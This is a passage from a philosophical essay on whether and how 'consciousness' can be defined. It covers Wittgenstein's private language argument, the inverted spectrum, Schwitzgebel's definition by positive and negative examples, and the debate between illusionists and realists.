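Law contrasts this with defining "puce" by a piece of coloured card. The card's owner can keep it in a drawer and take it out to check whether something he sees is puce. The diarist has no card, so he might try to check by recalling the first time he wrote "S", but Wittgenstein compares that to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

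### Weak memory, or nothing to remember?

For a long time, most commentators took this to be an argument about memory. On their reading, the diarist might write "S" for an itch in March and a tingle in April and never notice the mistake. That is a weak reason to say that "S" means nothing, because people also misremember what public words mean, and their memories are usually good enough.

The philosopher Francis Lin turned this into a challenge. If the diarist named his sensation five minutes ago and has a good memory, he should be able to have a private language for at least five minutes. Fan (2021), in *A Critical Discussion of the "Memory-Challenge"*, replies that the newspaper example has nothing to do with how often memory fails. A second copy of the newspaper wouldn't confirm the first even if the newspaper had never printed a mistake. The diarist needs a reason independent of his memory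 to believe that this is S again.

Law argues that a person can follow a rule without being able to check that he is doing so. He imagines a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks the prisoner begins to wonder whether "!" is for days with a rat or days without one. He has no written key and nobody to ask. Yet he has been following a rule all along, and if he writes "!" the next time he sees a rat, he will be using it correctly. The example shows that the user of a sign needn't be able to check his use of it. It doesn't show that a sign could have a meaning when nobody could possibly check it, because a guard who watched the cell for a month could work out what "!" meant, and nobody could do this for "S".

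The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developing a suggestion by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, defends a reading that doesn't depend on memory. On this reading, we should doubt whether the diarist ever named anything, so he may have no definition to remember. Suppose he has a dull ache over his left eye on Monday and writes "S". On Tuesday he has a sharp pain over the same eye, and on Wednesday a dull ache in his knee. If "S" names pain of any sort, he should write it on both Tuesday and Wednesday. If it names the dullness, he should write it only on Wednesday, and if it names pain in that place, only on Tuesday. A perfect memory of Monday wouldn't tell him which it names, because he would remember only the ache and the mark.

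The diarist faces the same difficulty as with the pencil and the word "tove", except that nobody can correct him. He can't solve it by letting "S" mean whatever he is feeling now, because he would then redefine the sign each time and never report anything with it. Nor can he say that it names a *sensation*, because "sensation" is a word of the common language. Wittgenstein adds that even "has" and "something" belong to that language.

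Law objects that this shows only that a language can't begin with a bare act of pointing. Public language must have begun in some other way, and he asks why a private one couldn't begin that way too. Wittgenstein could answer that before people had words, they already shared activities such as crying out, warning each other and fetching things, and words could become part of these. The diarist has no such activity for "S" to become part of. This makes it hard to imagine how a private language would start, but it doesn't prove that none could.

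Unlike the diarist, Ruth already speaks English, so if she decides to call a dull ache over her left eye "S", she knows what will count as another one and can explain the word to her doctor. Wittgenstein's argument is against the idea that attending alone, without already having a language, could teach Ruth or Tom what "experience" means. It doesn't rule out Ruth naming her headaches or asking Tom to attend to his.

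### The beetle in the box

People often feel that they know what "pain" means only from their own case. Wittgenstein asks us to suppose that everyone has a box with something in it, which they all call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only by looking at his own. Each box might then hold something different, or something that keeps changing, or nothing. If these people still had a use for the word "beetle", it couldn't be to name the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how anyone used the word.

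Wittgenstein did not deny that pains exist, though readers sometimes conclude that he did. He considered this objection himself and rejected it, saying that a sensation "is not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either". He argued that if we think of a pain as an object that only its owner can see, and of "pain" as its label, then the object is irrelevant to the meaning of the word. Since pain obviously is relevant to what we mean by "pain", he thought we should give up this picture.

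The example makes the contents of the boxes more arbitrary than sensations seem to be. Nothing in the story connects what is in a box with anything that happens to its owner, whereas pins cause pains and pains make people wince. *Last Rites for the Private Language Argument* (2017), which calls the argument a "multi-layered confusion", contends that Wittgenstein's remarks about the private object commit him to rejecting the principle of "like cause, like effect". If the same pin pricks two people with similar fingers and nervous systems, we have some reason to expect similar pains. This is a reason to think that people's sensations are alike, but it doesn't explain how anyone could have learned the word "pain" by attending only to their own.

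### Replies on behalf of the diarist

The philosopher A. J. Ayer (1954), in *Can there be a private language?*, objected that checking has to stop somewhere. Suppose I think my train leaves at ten past four and I check the timetable at the station. I still have to recognise the figures on the board. If I distrust my eyes and ask the man beside me, I have to recognise his words. Unless people can recognise some things without a further check, no test can be complete. Ayer saw no reason why I could recognise a figure four in this way but the diarist couldn't recognise a sensation.

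This is a strong reply to the demand for a check, but it is weaker against the reading on which the argument is about meaning. Someone who recognises a four already knows what makes a figure a four, whereas the diarist hasn't settled what makes a feeling an S.

Ayer also imagined a Robinson Crusoe who is alone on his island from infancy and invents words for what he finds there. Asaro (1994), in *A Case for Private Language*, notes that Crusoe's language is solitary only by chance and could become social. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Wittgenstein could accept it. Another castaway could learn Crusoe's word for a parrot by watching him use it. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* points out that the argument about the diary may still exclude Crusoe, since he too has only his own memory to rely on. This is a good objection to the reading about weak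 memory, but it is weaker against the other reading, because there are parrots on the island whether or not Crusoe remembers them, and what he does with them can show what he means.

Ayer wanted to go further and let Crusoe name his sensations, and Crusoe probably could. But if Crusoe winces and holds his foot whenever he uses a certain word, the other castaway could learn that word too, so it would not be private in Wittgenstein's sense.

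P. F. Strawson, reviewing the *Philosophical Investigations* in 1954, thought that Wittgenstein had made too much of the naming ceremony. A man might be struck by how a certain sensation kept returning and fall into the habit of making a mark each time. This story is more natural and avoids the oddity of pointing inward. But it assumes that the *same* sensation keeps returning, and on the reading about meaning, the question is what would make a later feeling the same. Strawson's other criticism is more successful. He thought Wittgenstein wavered between two claims. Strawson rejected the first, that no words name sensations. He accepted the second, that people can share a language for sensations only under certain conditions, such as there being outward signs of pain. Someone who agrees with him can say that "pain" names a sensation and also that nobody could have taught us the word if pain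 had no outward signs.

Other philosophers hold that we can form some concepts directly from experience. In Chalmers's 2003 account, Mary leaves her black-and-white basement, sees a tomato and attends to the quality of her experience. She can then think of it as "whatever quality red things usually cause in people", or as *that* quality, using a concept that, for Chalmers, has the quality itself as a part. She doesn't need to match the experience against a remembered sample, because the experience is part of the thought.

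Law replies to one version of Wittgenstein's argument, which he takes from Hacker. In this version, the diarist must recall his original sample of S to tell whether a feeling is S, but he can't recall the right sample unless he already knows what "S" means. Law replies that we can pick out a red flower without consulting a mental sample, as Wittgenstein insisted, so the diarist may be able to recognise S without one too.

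Chalmers's account does less to explain what would count as a mistake. While Mary is looking at the tomato, her thought "this is *that* quality" can hardly be wrong, and Wittgenstein would say that for the same reason it can hardly be right. Chalmers allows that she also has a concept that outlasts the experience. She could misapply that concept, but only if it determines whether a slightly more orange tomato has *that* quality or another one. A defender can appeal to natural likeness. A headache is more like a toothache than like the smell of coffee, whatever anyone says about them, so the diarist may be attending to a kind that already existed. That narrows the possibilities a good deal, but it doesn't determine whether the kind is this sort of headache, headaches in general, or pain.

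Even if Chalmers is right, he has explained only how Mary forms a concept for herself. Ruth can't give Tom such a concept. She can only hope that he forms one like hers when he attends to his headache.

### How people learn the word "pain"

Adults do manage to teach children to talk about their sensations. Wittgenstein suggests that the children learn words to use in place of natural expressions. When a child hurts herself and cries, adults teach her exclamations such as "ow" and later sentences such as "it hurts". Wittgenstein denies that "pain" therefore means crying. The child's crying didn't describe anything, and when she says "it hurts", she isn't describing her crying but expressing her pain in a new way.

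Fan adds that this works only because natural expressions are much the same in everyone and stay the same over time. If you laughed when you were in pain and everyone else cried, you would have great trouble learning what they meant by "pain". Fan also admits that many words for sensations, such as "pins and needles", have no natural expression to replace.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave a fuller account in 1945. He asked how a community can teach someone to report an event inside her own body when the teachers have no access to it, and he found four ways:

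1. Teachers can go by something public that usually accompanies the private event. A blind pupil can learn the names of objects on a tray by touch from a teacher who identifies them by sight. Similarly, an adult sees a child's knee hit the pavement and supplies the word "hurt" for what the child feels.
2. They can go by the child's other responses to the same event. A child who groans and holds her jaw may learn "toothache" from a parent who can't see anything wrong with the tooth. This is close to Wittgenstein's suggestion.
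3. They can teach words for what she is visibly doing. A child who learns to say "I'm talking" also feels herself talk, so later she can report that she is talking to herself under her breath, when nobody else could know.
4. She can extend a word by herself because of some resemblance. Having learned "agitated" for choppy water, she may use it for her own state of mind.

Skinner thought all four ways of teaching a child words for sensations were unreliable. The parent may mistake an earache for a toothache, and nobody can tell exactly which resemblance led the child to a metaphor. He used this to explain why people speak less precisely about their sensations than about the things around them. Colour words are easier to teach because teacher and pupil can look at the same crayon.

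Wittgenstein suggests that this difference is less deep than it seems. He imagines a world in which patches on leaves and stones hurt the skin of anyone who touches them. People there would speak of "pain-patches" as we speak of red patches, and they could point them out to each other. Even in our world, someone who didn't understand the word "pain" could learn it from a pin-prick and the remark "See, that's what pain is!" So one person can point another to an experience by causing him to have it. As with the banjo, only his later use of the word will show whether he has understood.

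A word that nobody taught its user can also gain a use by being connected to something public. Wittgenstein's diarist might find that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S", so he can tell that it is rising without an instrument. But as long as he is right about his blood pressure, it no longer matters whether he has the same sensation every time, and "S" might as well mean "my blood pressure is rising".

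People can't learn "consciousness", in the sense of experience, directly by any of Skinner's routes. A blow usually accompanies pain, and groaning expresses it, but no one event accompanies all experiences and no cry expresses them in general. People have to learn the word through others they already know, such as "hurt", "see" and "dream". This makes Tom's position easier to understand, because he uses all of those words as Ruth does, but nobody ever taught him the further step that she finds so easy.

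### The same words for different colours

Suppose Ruth and Tom have learned color words perfectly. Both call tomatoes red and grass green, and both say that orange lies between red and yellow. Their experiences could still differ greatly, as John Locke pointed out in 1690. A violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would have learned "blue" and "yellow" from the same flowers, so they would sort flowers alike and never discover the difference. Philosophers call this possibility the inverted spectrum.

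If Tom's colours are inverted, he still passes every test a teacher could set. He picks out the right crayon, stops at red lights and says that his tomatoes look red. Normally, if two people use a word in the same way, we can tell that they mean the same by it. But Ruth can still wonder whether tomatoes look the same to Tom as they do to her. If "red" names the way tomatoes look to the speaker, she can also wonder whether he means what she does by the word. Wittgenstein allows that different groups of people might have different sensations of red, though nobody could verify it. *Subjective Experience*, an Oxford thesis, calls our belief that other people's experiences are like ours a kind of faith, and argues that a word for a sensation must refer to the same quality in everyone.

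The philosopher Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, thought it was meaningless to doubt whether two people who order all colours in the same way see them alike. He held that a statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true, and he thought no observation could bear on this. Few philosophers now accept so strict a rule. We can't find out how many rats lived in London on a particular day in 1400, but there was some number. Schlick could answer that somebody alive at the time could have counted the rats, whereas nobody could have compared the two people's experiences.

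Sydney Shoemaker defended the doubt that two people see colours alike by starting with one person. If Tom woke up one morning and found that grass looked red and tomatoes looked green, he would notice and say so. The idea of such a change therefore makes sense, and if colours can be inverted within one life, it is hard to see why they couldn't differ between two people from birth. Dennett disputed this. A patient who wakes after an operation to find that grass looks red may suppose that the surgeons switched the signals from his eyes, but they might instead have altered his memories of how grass used to look. He would notice the same thing either way, so he couldn't tell from his experience which had happened. Dennett concluded that there are no such private qualities to be inverted. Shoemaker's defenders can reply that there may be a difference that the patient can't detect this way, and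 that a brain surgeon could find out what had been done to him.

C. L. Hardin raised a more practical objection, that human colours aren't symmetrical enough to swap without anyone noticing. Yellow turns brown when it gets dark enough, and most people see brown as a different colour, whereas dark blue still looks blue. If yellow things looked to Tom as blue things look to Ruth, he would see a yellow cloth in deepening shadow as a single colour getting darker, and he would wonder why other people had a separate word for it. This makes a complete and undetectable inversion unlikely in humans, but it leaves open whether creatures with more symmetrical colours could exist and whether people's experiences differ in smaller ways.

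The story of the inverted spectrum may help Tom understand what Ruth means by "experience", because it describes two people who agree in everything they say and do but still differ in something. If he can make sense of the difference, he has understood her, even though neither of them can find out whether it exists. But he may say that if he and Ruth react to colours in the same way, he can't see what other difference there could be between them.

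## Can consciousness be defined by listing examples?

When Ruth offered Tom her headache as an example of experience, she had nothing to contrast it with. John Searle supplies a contrast by defining consciousness as something that starts when we wake and stops in dreamless sleep. He admitted that nobody can define consciousness without going in a circle, so he has to rely on when it starts and stops to show a listener what he means.

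Block accepts that all we can do is point to phenomenal consciousness, but he objects that Searle's definition "points to too many things". Phenomenal consciousness normally begins when a person wakes, but so do access consciousness and the ability to keep track of one's own thoughts, so describing when consciousness occurs doesn't show which of these Searle means.

People still write definitions like this. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) define consciousness as subjective experience, "broadly construed", and say that it ranges from wakefulness to what it is like to be in a state. An encyclopedia has to cover a whole field, but this definition wouldn't help someone tell which of these things a speaker meant.

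Block points to phenomenal consciousness with rough synonyms, then examples. He says we have phenomenally conscious states when we see, hear, smell, taste and have pains, and he would also include thoughts, wants and emotions. He notes that hearing a sound from the left is a different experience from hearing it from the right. But someone who hears a sound from the left can usually say so and turn her head, so this is also an example of access consciousness. Each of Block's examples has many features, and a listener who gets only positive examples can't tell which features to ignore.

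### Schwitzgebel's examples and non-examples

Schwitzgebel thinks Searle, Block and Chalmers all defined consciousness partly by example and did it reasonably well. But he thinks they gave too few negative examples (cases the word does not cover) and that some of their positive examples were vague or disputable. In 2016, after rejecting the other usual kinds of definition, he tried to give a better definition by example.

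Schwitzgebel asks his readers to produce many of the positive examples as they read. If you press the heels of your palms against your closed eyes for several seconds, you will probably see a swarm of colours and shapes. If you cup a hand over one ear, what you hear will change. You can stroke your chin, sip a drink, picture the Eiffel Tower, or hear "Happy Birthday" in your head. You can also remember being afraid after a near-accident on the road, craving a dessert, or thinking "what a jerk!" about somebody rude. He also includes dreams and the similar experiences we normally assume other people have.

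Ruth can't show Tom the colours she sees when she presses on her eyes, but she can tell him how to see some himself. This is a gentler method than teaching "pain" with a pin, and it depends less on the word "experience". Schwitzgebel says that the word often means phenomenal consciousness in normal English, but Sytsma and Fischer's *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, the count of word uses described earlier, found that it seldom did outside universities. Schwitzgebel uses the word only to help readers find the examples, and the instruction to press on your eyes works without it.

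His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fats in your gut and the release of growth hormone in your brain. Others involve the mind more directly. Before anyone mentioned it, you were ready to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four", but you presumably had no experience of being ready. The same goes for a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, and for a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another image masks it. You also don't see the space behind your head or feel the smoothness of a desk you aren't touching.

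Of all the features that run through the first list and are missing from the second, Schwitzgebel takes phenomenal consciousness to be the "most folk psychologically obvious" one. That is, the feature must be obvious to our everyday understanding of minds, without any theory. He needs this restriction because countless other features would also fit the examples, such as being conscious within 30 miles of the Earth's surface. He tells readers not to be so clever, and to choose the feature that "kind of smacks you in the face".

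The negative examples draw distinctions that Searle's definition couldn't. Your gut absorbs fat while you are awake, so being awake at the time can't be what makes something an experience. The readiness to say "twenty-four" helps to separate experience from access. That information is available for reasoning and speech all day, so it seems to count as access-conscious on Block's original definition, which required only that information be "poised" for use. If you have no experience of it, experience and access in that sense are different.

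Block has since changed his definition, partly because being poised is a lasting readiness, whereas an experience is an event. He now says information is access-conscious when the mind broadcasts it for use. Your unused knowledge of the six times table isn't being broadcast, so this example no longer separates experience from access, and it is hard to find another on Schwitzgebel's lists that does.

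### Room to wonder

Schwitzgebel can exclude broadcasting another way, because he requires that the definition leave us able to wonder, at least briefly, about questions that were unclear before we had it. If "consciousness" meant broadcasting, we couldn't wonder whether an experience might occur without being broadcast, because the answer would follow from the meaning of the word.

Schwitzgebel keeps disputed cases off both lists for the same reason. Some researchers think you feel your feet in your shoes all day, and others think you feel them only when you pay attention. Schwitzgebel doesn't list the feeling as a positive example or unfelt knowledge of your feet as a negative one.

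Schwitzgebel also leaves snails out of his examples. A snail touched on its eyestalk would be conscious if "conscious" meant "sensitive to touch", but not if it meant "able to report its states by sophisticated introspection". He wants a concept that leaves open whether the snail is conscious, so that we have to find out. He even wonders whether the United States as a whole might have experiences, though he doubts that many people will join him.

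Ruth could use the snail to check whether Tom has understood her. He already agrees with her about the dreamer and the shopkeeper, so those cases wouldn't reveal a misunderstanding. If Tom says the snail isn't conscious because it can't report anything, and that this is simply what the word means, he has picked out a different feature from the one Schwitzgebel intends. If he says the snail probably isn't conscious but he would like some evidence, he may have picked out the right one. The check isn't perfect, because Schwitzgebel asks only that people wonder for a moment, and Tom may have wondered about snails years ago and come to a firm view.

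Schwitzgebel compares his method to teaching the word "pink" to someone whose language has no such word. You show her a pink pen, a pink shirt and a pink light, and mention cherry blossom and ham. You also show her reds, oranges and pale blues and say they aren't pink. It would be odd if she asked whether pink things had to be less than six miles wide, or refused to use the word until you had explained what colours ultimately are. She will soon sort new things much as you do, though she will still have trouble with a shade that is nearly red and with socks she only glimpsed.

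The comparison shows that someone can learn a word for a simple quality without an analysis or a theory. But it makes teaching the word "consciousness" look easier than it is, because a teacher and pupil can both see a pink shirt and hold it next to an orange one. Nobody can compare a headache with the growth of a fingernail in this way, because the pupil knows that her nails are growing only from seeing that they are longer than they were last week.

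The philosopher Tim Bayne also defends the use of examples, but with more reservations. In his Noema essay *Exploring The Boundaries Of Consciousness*, he asks readers to think of how the purple of a flowering jacaranda looks to them, the taste of a creamy curry, or a childhood memory. He calls this approach "perhaps the best that we can do". People willingly extend the word "consciousness" to the sensory overload of a psychedelic drug and the mental emptiness of Buddhist meditation. But Bayne thinks that the further we go from familiar human cases, the less clear it is that we are still talking about the same thing. He gives the example of a crocodile, whose experience is likely to be vastly different from ours.

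For Schwitzgebel, the snail is like the glimpsed socks, which were either pink or not, though we didn't see them well enough to know. Bayne's doubt about the crocodile is more like the doubt about the shade that is nearly red, which we can see clearly without knowing whether the word "pink" covers it. A pupil who is unsure about that shade can look at pinks that are closer and closer to red, but we can't do the same for the crocodile, because all the examples we can produce for ourselves are human.

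### When the examples fail

Schwitzgebel says his definition fails if the positive examples have nothing important in common, if the audience finds two features equally obvious, or if it finds none obvious.

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), the philosopher Josh Weisberg asked whether we might one day discover that examples of consciousness such as sensations, mental images and emotions share no single property. Schwitzgebel replied that this would surprise him but that he wouldn't rule it out. He worries less about a few of the examples being wrong. Ancient people who pointed at the night sky and talked about stars may have included some planets, and they were wrong about what stars are, but they were still talking about stars.

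A discovery about the brain probably wouldn't be enough to show that the examples have nothing in common. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but they still look much alike. Seeing and being afraid might likewise turn out to depend on very different brain processes, yet they could still be alike in the obvious way Schwitzgebel describes.

The examples might also resemble each other only loosely, as tables do. Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. We can teach the word "table" by example, so Schwitzgebel's method could still work if "conscious" were a word like "table". But once we know all about the rock, there is nothing left to find out about whether it is a table. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, thinks that "conscious" probably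 picks out a natural kind, though one with fuzzy edges, and he expects to learn something if we ever settle whether snails are conscious.

If experience extends beyond attention, "experience" and "experience that you are paying attention to" could be equally obvious features that both fit all of Schwitzgebel's examples. Only the first could include the feeling of your feet in your shoes while your attention is elsewhere. Schwitzgebel tells anyone who finds both features equally obvious to choose the one that leaves open whether you have that feeling. This instruction is clear, but it helps only someone who has noticed both features.

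He admits that he relies on what his audience will find natural. When he draws rectangles on the left of a page for his eight-year-old daughter and other shapes on the right, she could conclude that a rectangle has to be on the left, but he knows that she won't because he knows how eight-year-olds think. It is less certain that all adults will find the same feature obvious in his examples of consciousness. Lay people in the robot experiments treated seeing red and feeling pain quite differently. SelfAwarePatterns' *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* (2023) also discusses studies in which people group mental states under body, heart and mind. These results count only a little against him, since people who sort cutlery into knives, forks and spoons can still see that it is all cutlery. The robot experiments also don't show how well his definition would work, because nobody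 in them got a list of negative examples.

A listener may also see no common feature in the examples. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns remembers first reading Chalmers, Nagel and Block and not understanding what they were talking about. They were pointing to something they took to be obvious, but it wasn't obvious to him. Block once answered such people, half in jest, with a remark about jazz that he credited to Louis Armstrong: "If you got to ask, you ain't never gonna get to know."

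When a listener still doesn't understand what "consciousness" means, Schwitzgebel recommends giving more examples. He warns against explaining that you mean the events we know most directly and infallibly, or the ones that science can't reduce to anything physical, because a listener who doubts the added claim may think he has a reason to doubt that there are any experiences. Schwitzgebel returned to this warning in *Inflate and Explode* (2020). If the listener has gone through a long list of examples without understanding, though, a longer one may not help.

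### Ordinary Person Keith

Keith Frankish, whose denial of phenomenal consciousness Schwitzgebel was answering, wrote a dialogue summarized in downes.ca's *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (2023). According to the summary, the dialogue is about whether there is a minimal, theory-neutral idea of phenomenal consciousness that everyone can agree picks out something real. Most people would quickly say yes, but an ordinary person has no real answer when asked what his various experiences have in common. To him, seeing blue is just seeing blue, and feeling pain is just feeling pain.

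Schwitzgebel answered that we can use "consciousness" for whatever the things he calls conscious share and the other things lack. This assumes that the things he calls conscious do share something, which the dialogue was meant to make us doubt.

A better reason not to be troubled by the ordinary person's silence is that people can recognize a feature they can't describe. If you ask someone what tomatoes and blood have in common and don't let her say "red", she may be stuck too, although she can easily sort red things from green ones. The question in the dialogue also leaves out the negative examples. Someone asked what seeing blue and feeling pain share may look for an extra ingredient, like a faint hum, and find nothing. If you ask him instead how the two differ from the growth of his fingernails, he will probably say that he notices the blue and the pain. That is a common feature, though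 it may not be the one Schwitzgebel means. Tom would also say that he notices them, but he would mean that his brain represents them and can report them.

The summary ends with the question of why we need consciousness if we can describe what is happening in the neurons and it adds nothing to the explanation. We need a word for what we want explained before we can explain it. A neuroscientist who compares the brain's response to a word that a volunteer saw with its response to a word that was masked so the volunteer didn't see it has to be able to say how the two cases differ for the volunteer. A definition by example lets her do that, even if the explanation turns out to mention only neurons.

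François Kammerer, who like Frankish denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, raised a harder objection in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post. He asked how anyone picks out the obvious feature, and saw two possibilities. Our brains may just attach the same label to all these states without giving us any information about them. In that case we have almost no grasp of what the states share, and the examples show only that we tend to apply the label. Or introspection may already describe the states as being of a certain kind, and then the description may be wrong.

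Kammerer thinks introspection does describe our experiences, but incorrectly. He can't make sense of something that seems to a person exactly like pain but isn't pain. He concludes that we represent experiences as things that must be just as they seem, and he finds this hard to reconcile with experiences being physical.

Schwitzgebel sided roughly with the view that introspection describes our experiences. He thinks we already know implicitly what the examples have in common, and that this knowledge needn't include anything dubious. He also thinks people can be badly mistaken about an experience even while attending carefully to it as it happens. But a listener can still assume a dubious claim that the definition leaves out. The comparison with the stars is only partly reassuring, because the ancients could be wrong about what a star is without being wrong about how it appears, whereas Kammerer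 claims we are wrong about how our own experiences appear to us.

### Must the negative examples really be unconscious?

Schwitzgebel often says "presumably" when he gives his negative examples, and for good reason. The evidence that people don't experience a masked picture is mainly that they say they saw nothing. But they might have had an experience they can't report, as Block thinks a man who represses a memory might, or one they have forgotten, as might happen on a night that seems dreamless. Anyone who concludes from their reports that they had no experience of the picture is assuming that people can report all their experiences, which is one of the questions Schwitzgebel wanted to leave open.

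This matters less than it seems if we only want to explain the word. Suppose that panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, is true, and that even the growth of a fingernail involves some faint experience. Schwitzgebel says we might still use his definition by taking the word to mean the feature that the positive examples have and that people falsely assume the negative examples lack. Similarly, a teacher might explain "poisonous" by naming some deadly mushrooms and adding that the ones in the supermarket aren't poisonous. If a chemist later found poison in those too, the pupil would understand the news.

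The philosopher P. D. Magnus pointed out that the negative examples presuppose that some things happen without anyone experiencing them. An idealist, who believes that only minds and their contents exist, might deny this. Schwitzgebel suggested adding the words "if such things exist".

A negative example therefore doesn't have to be unconscious, but the speaker and the listener both have to assume that it is. If Ruth offered the snail as a negative example and Tom thought snails could feel, he would look for a feature that snails lack and might settle on the ability to talk. Fingernails are a safer choice than masked pictures, because few people have views about fingernails that would get in the way.

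A scientist can explain the word "consciousness" to her readers by giving a masked picture as an example of something they don't experience, but she can't then report that as a finding. If her results depend on volunteers having had no experience of the picture, she needs evidence for that, and their failure to mention one may not be enough.

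## Is the dispute over whether consciousness exists a dispute about words?

Keith Frankish accepts Schwitzgebel's examples but defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Phenomenal realists hold that it does exist, and many of them find illusionism so absurd that they suspect its supporters of using the term for something else. If definitions can settle disputes about consciousness, a good one ought to show whether this suspicion is right.

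Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, introduces his view with an analogy to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought alone. Scientists studying a man who seems to have this power could accept that he has it and revise physics to make room for psychic forces, accept that he has it and explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or deny that he has it and find out how he does the trick. Dualists, who think that experience is not physical, are like the scientists who revise physics. Most physicalists, who think that everything is physical, are like those who turn to electromagnetism, and illusionists are like those who look for the trick.

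On Frankish's account, when a person has a headache, her brain represents something as wrong in her head, and this changes what she thinks, wants and does. She can tell when she is in this state, but introspection doesn't show her the details. She mistakes a complicated physical state for one simple quality, the way it hurts. Frankish denies that this quality exists, and he calls the physical property she mistakes for it "quasi-phenomenal".

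He argues that if something resists physical explanation and appears from only one point of view, it is more likely to be an illusion than a new part of nature. He adds that a zombie would insist as firmly as we do that it has experiences, so our insisting is poor evidence that we have them. This wouldn't persuade Ruth, because she doesn't rely on reports to know that her own head hurts.

### Rich definitions and thin ones

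Frankish challenges realists to say exactly what they believe in. If they define phenomenal consciousness as something private, indescribable, and impossible for its owner to be wrong about, it probably doesn't exist. Most physicalist realists would agree, because they think people are mistaken to credit experience with these features. If realists instead define it as whatever physical property makes people judge that their headaches have a feel, it exists, but illusionists believe in it too, and the two sides have nothing left to dispute.

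A realist won't be happy with the thin definition, as a comparison with psychokinesis shows. If "psychokinesis" means whatever makes people think that a man is moving things by thought, then psychokinesis exists, because threads and magnets can do that. But nobody who believed in psychokinesis meant tricks with threads and magnets. The realist needs a richer definition, which describes something that illusionists deny but that is still physical. Frankish doubts that such a definition exists. He asks what would be left of the feel of a headache if we gave up the idea that it is private, indescribable and independent of everything else.

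Schwitzgebel meant his definition by example to fill this gap. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish replied that illusionists can accept it. They agree that we have and can recognise the states on Schwitzgebel's list, and that these states may share some feature. They take that feature to be having properties that lead us to judge, wrongly, that the states have phenomenal qualities. In Frankish's view, the definition fails to meet his challenge because it doesn't describe anything an illusionist denies. But he thinks Schwitzgebel has done something more important by giving both sides a neutral description of what they are trying to explain.

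This is hardly a fault in the definition. If astronomers disagree about what stars are, they can't use a definition of "star" that one side has to reject. On Schwitzgebel's definition, the sentence "phenomenal consciousness exists" is true, and Frankish could sincerely say it. He avoids saying it because he expects realists to take him to believe in the qualities he rejects. The shared definition settles whether to accept the sentence, but not whether the states on the list have those qualities.

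### Six ways of explaining the term

Pete Mandik thinks that "phenomenal" has no clear content, so he would leave the question alone. Frankish disagrees. He says people learn the word through a kind of game in which they are asked to think of how coffee smells, or where the colour of an after-image is. They imagine zombies, and people who see red where others see green. They are told that science has found colours to be "in" us, and that experiences are private and indescribable. Frankish doubts that the resulting idea is fully coherent, but he thinks it means enough for someone to deny that it refers to anything real.

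Niikawa uses this game to find out what the two sides disagree about. He starts from Nagel's definition, as Stoljar analyses it. He then adds each of the five moves in the game to this definition, one at a time, and asks whether anybody could reasonably doubt that something fits the result. By this he means that there is a good reason to think that nothing does. We can't reasonably doubt that there are no round squares, because nobody has a good reason to believe in one. But we may reasonably doubt that it is raining, even when it looks like rain, if there is a realistic chance that our eyes are deceiving us. These are his verdicts:

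| How someone explains the term | What the definition requires | Can we reasonably doubt that anything fits? |
|---|---|---|
| "What it is like" | The person feels some way | No |
| Attending inwardly | The feeling is what she attends to when she names it | No |
| Zombies, inverted colours and Mary, on a strong reading | The feeling is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| The same stories, on a weak reading | The feeling seems different from anything physical or functional | No |
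| The science of colour, taste and smell | The person can feel colours, tastes and smells | No |
| Theoretical claims | The feeling is indescribable, private or intrinsic | Yes |
| No gap between appearance and reality | If she seems to feel something, she does | It depends on the rest of the definition |

The stories about zombies and Mary take up two rows because people can draw two conclusions from them. One is that feelings really are different from anything physical. That would conflict with physicalism, which Niikawa counts as a good reason to doubt that feelings exist. The other is that feelings only seem different, which an illusionist can accept and try to explain.

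Illusionists accept that we seem to have phenomenal consciousness, so if we define it as something we have whenever we seem to have it, they must accept that we do have it. They can't accept this if the definition also makes consciousness non-physical, but if it doesn't, Niikawa sees no reason for them to refuse.

He concludes that the dispute is about terminology, specifically whether the definition should include being non-physical and non-functional. He doesn't think this makes the dispute unimportant or easy to settle. Illusionists can point out that the term spread along with the thought experiments about zombies and Mary, and that without them we might as well say "consciousness". Realists can answer that Nagel's definition is the standard one, and that they need a term to show that they aren't defining consciousness by its function.

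Niikawa's conclusion doesn't fit Frankish's view very well, because Frankish denies that experiences have qualitative properties "whether physical or non-physical". Niikawa could correctly reply that Frankish rejects physical qualities because he can't see how a quality could be physical. But then the dispute is about what a quality could be as well as about a definition.

Niikawa also relies on illusionists agreeing that a person with a headache feels something "in the ordinary sense". Frankish does allow that there is something it is like to have a headache, if this means that the person's mind represents the headache to her. In that sense, he says, there is also something it is like to be a zombie. Ruth would say that zombies feel nothing. She and Frankish can both say "Ana feels something" and disagree about whether a zombie in Ana's place would feel it too. Perhaps they mean the same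 thing by "feels" and have different theories of it, or perhaps they mean different things and only appear to agree. Either way, they still disagree about something after accepting the same definition. Niikawa allows for this, since he says it remains a real question whether consciousness has a property left out of its definition.

### Hidden commitments

Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, describes a dilemma for illusionists, who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. If they define it in a loaded way, its existence is easy to deny, but they may be attacking a view that no realist holds. If they define it innocently, denying it seems foolish. Kammerer recommends the innocent definition. He argues that anyone who learns the concept from it ends up with one that is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded", and that this is the concept realists have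 in mind. If he is right, illusionists deny exactly what realists assert, and their dispute is not verbal.

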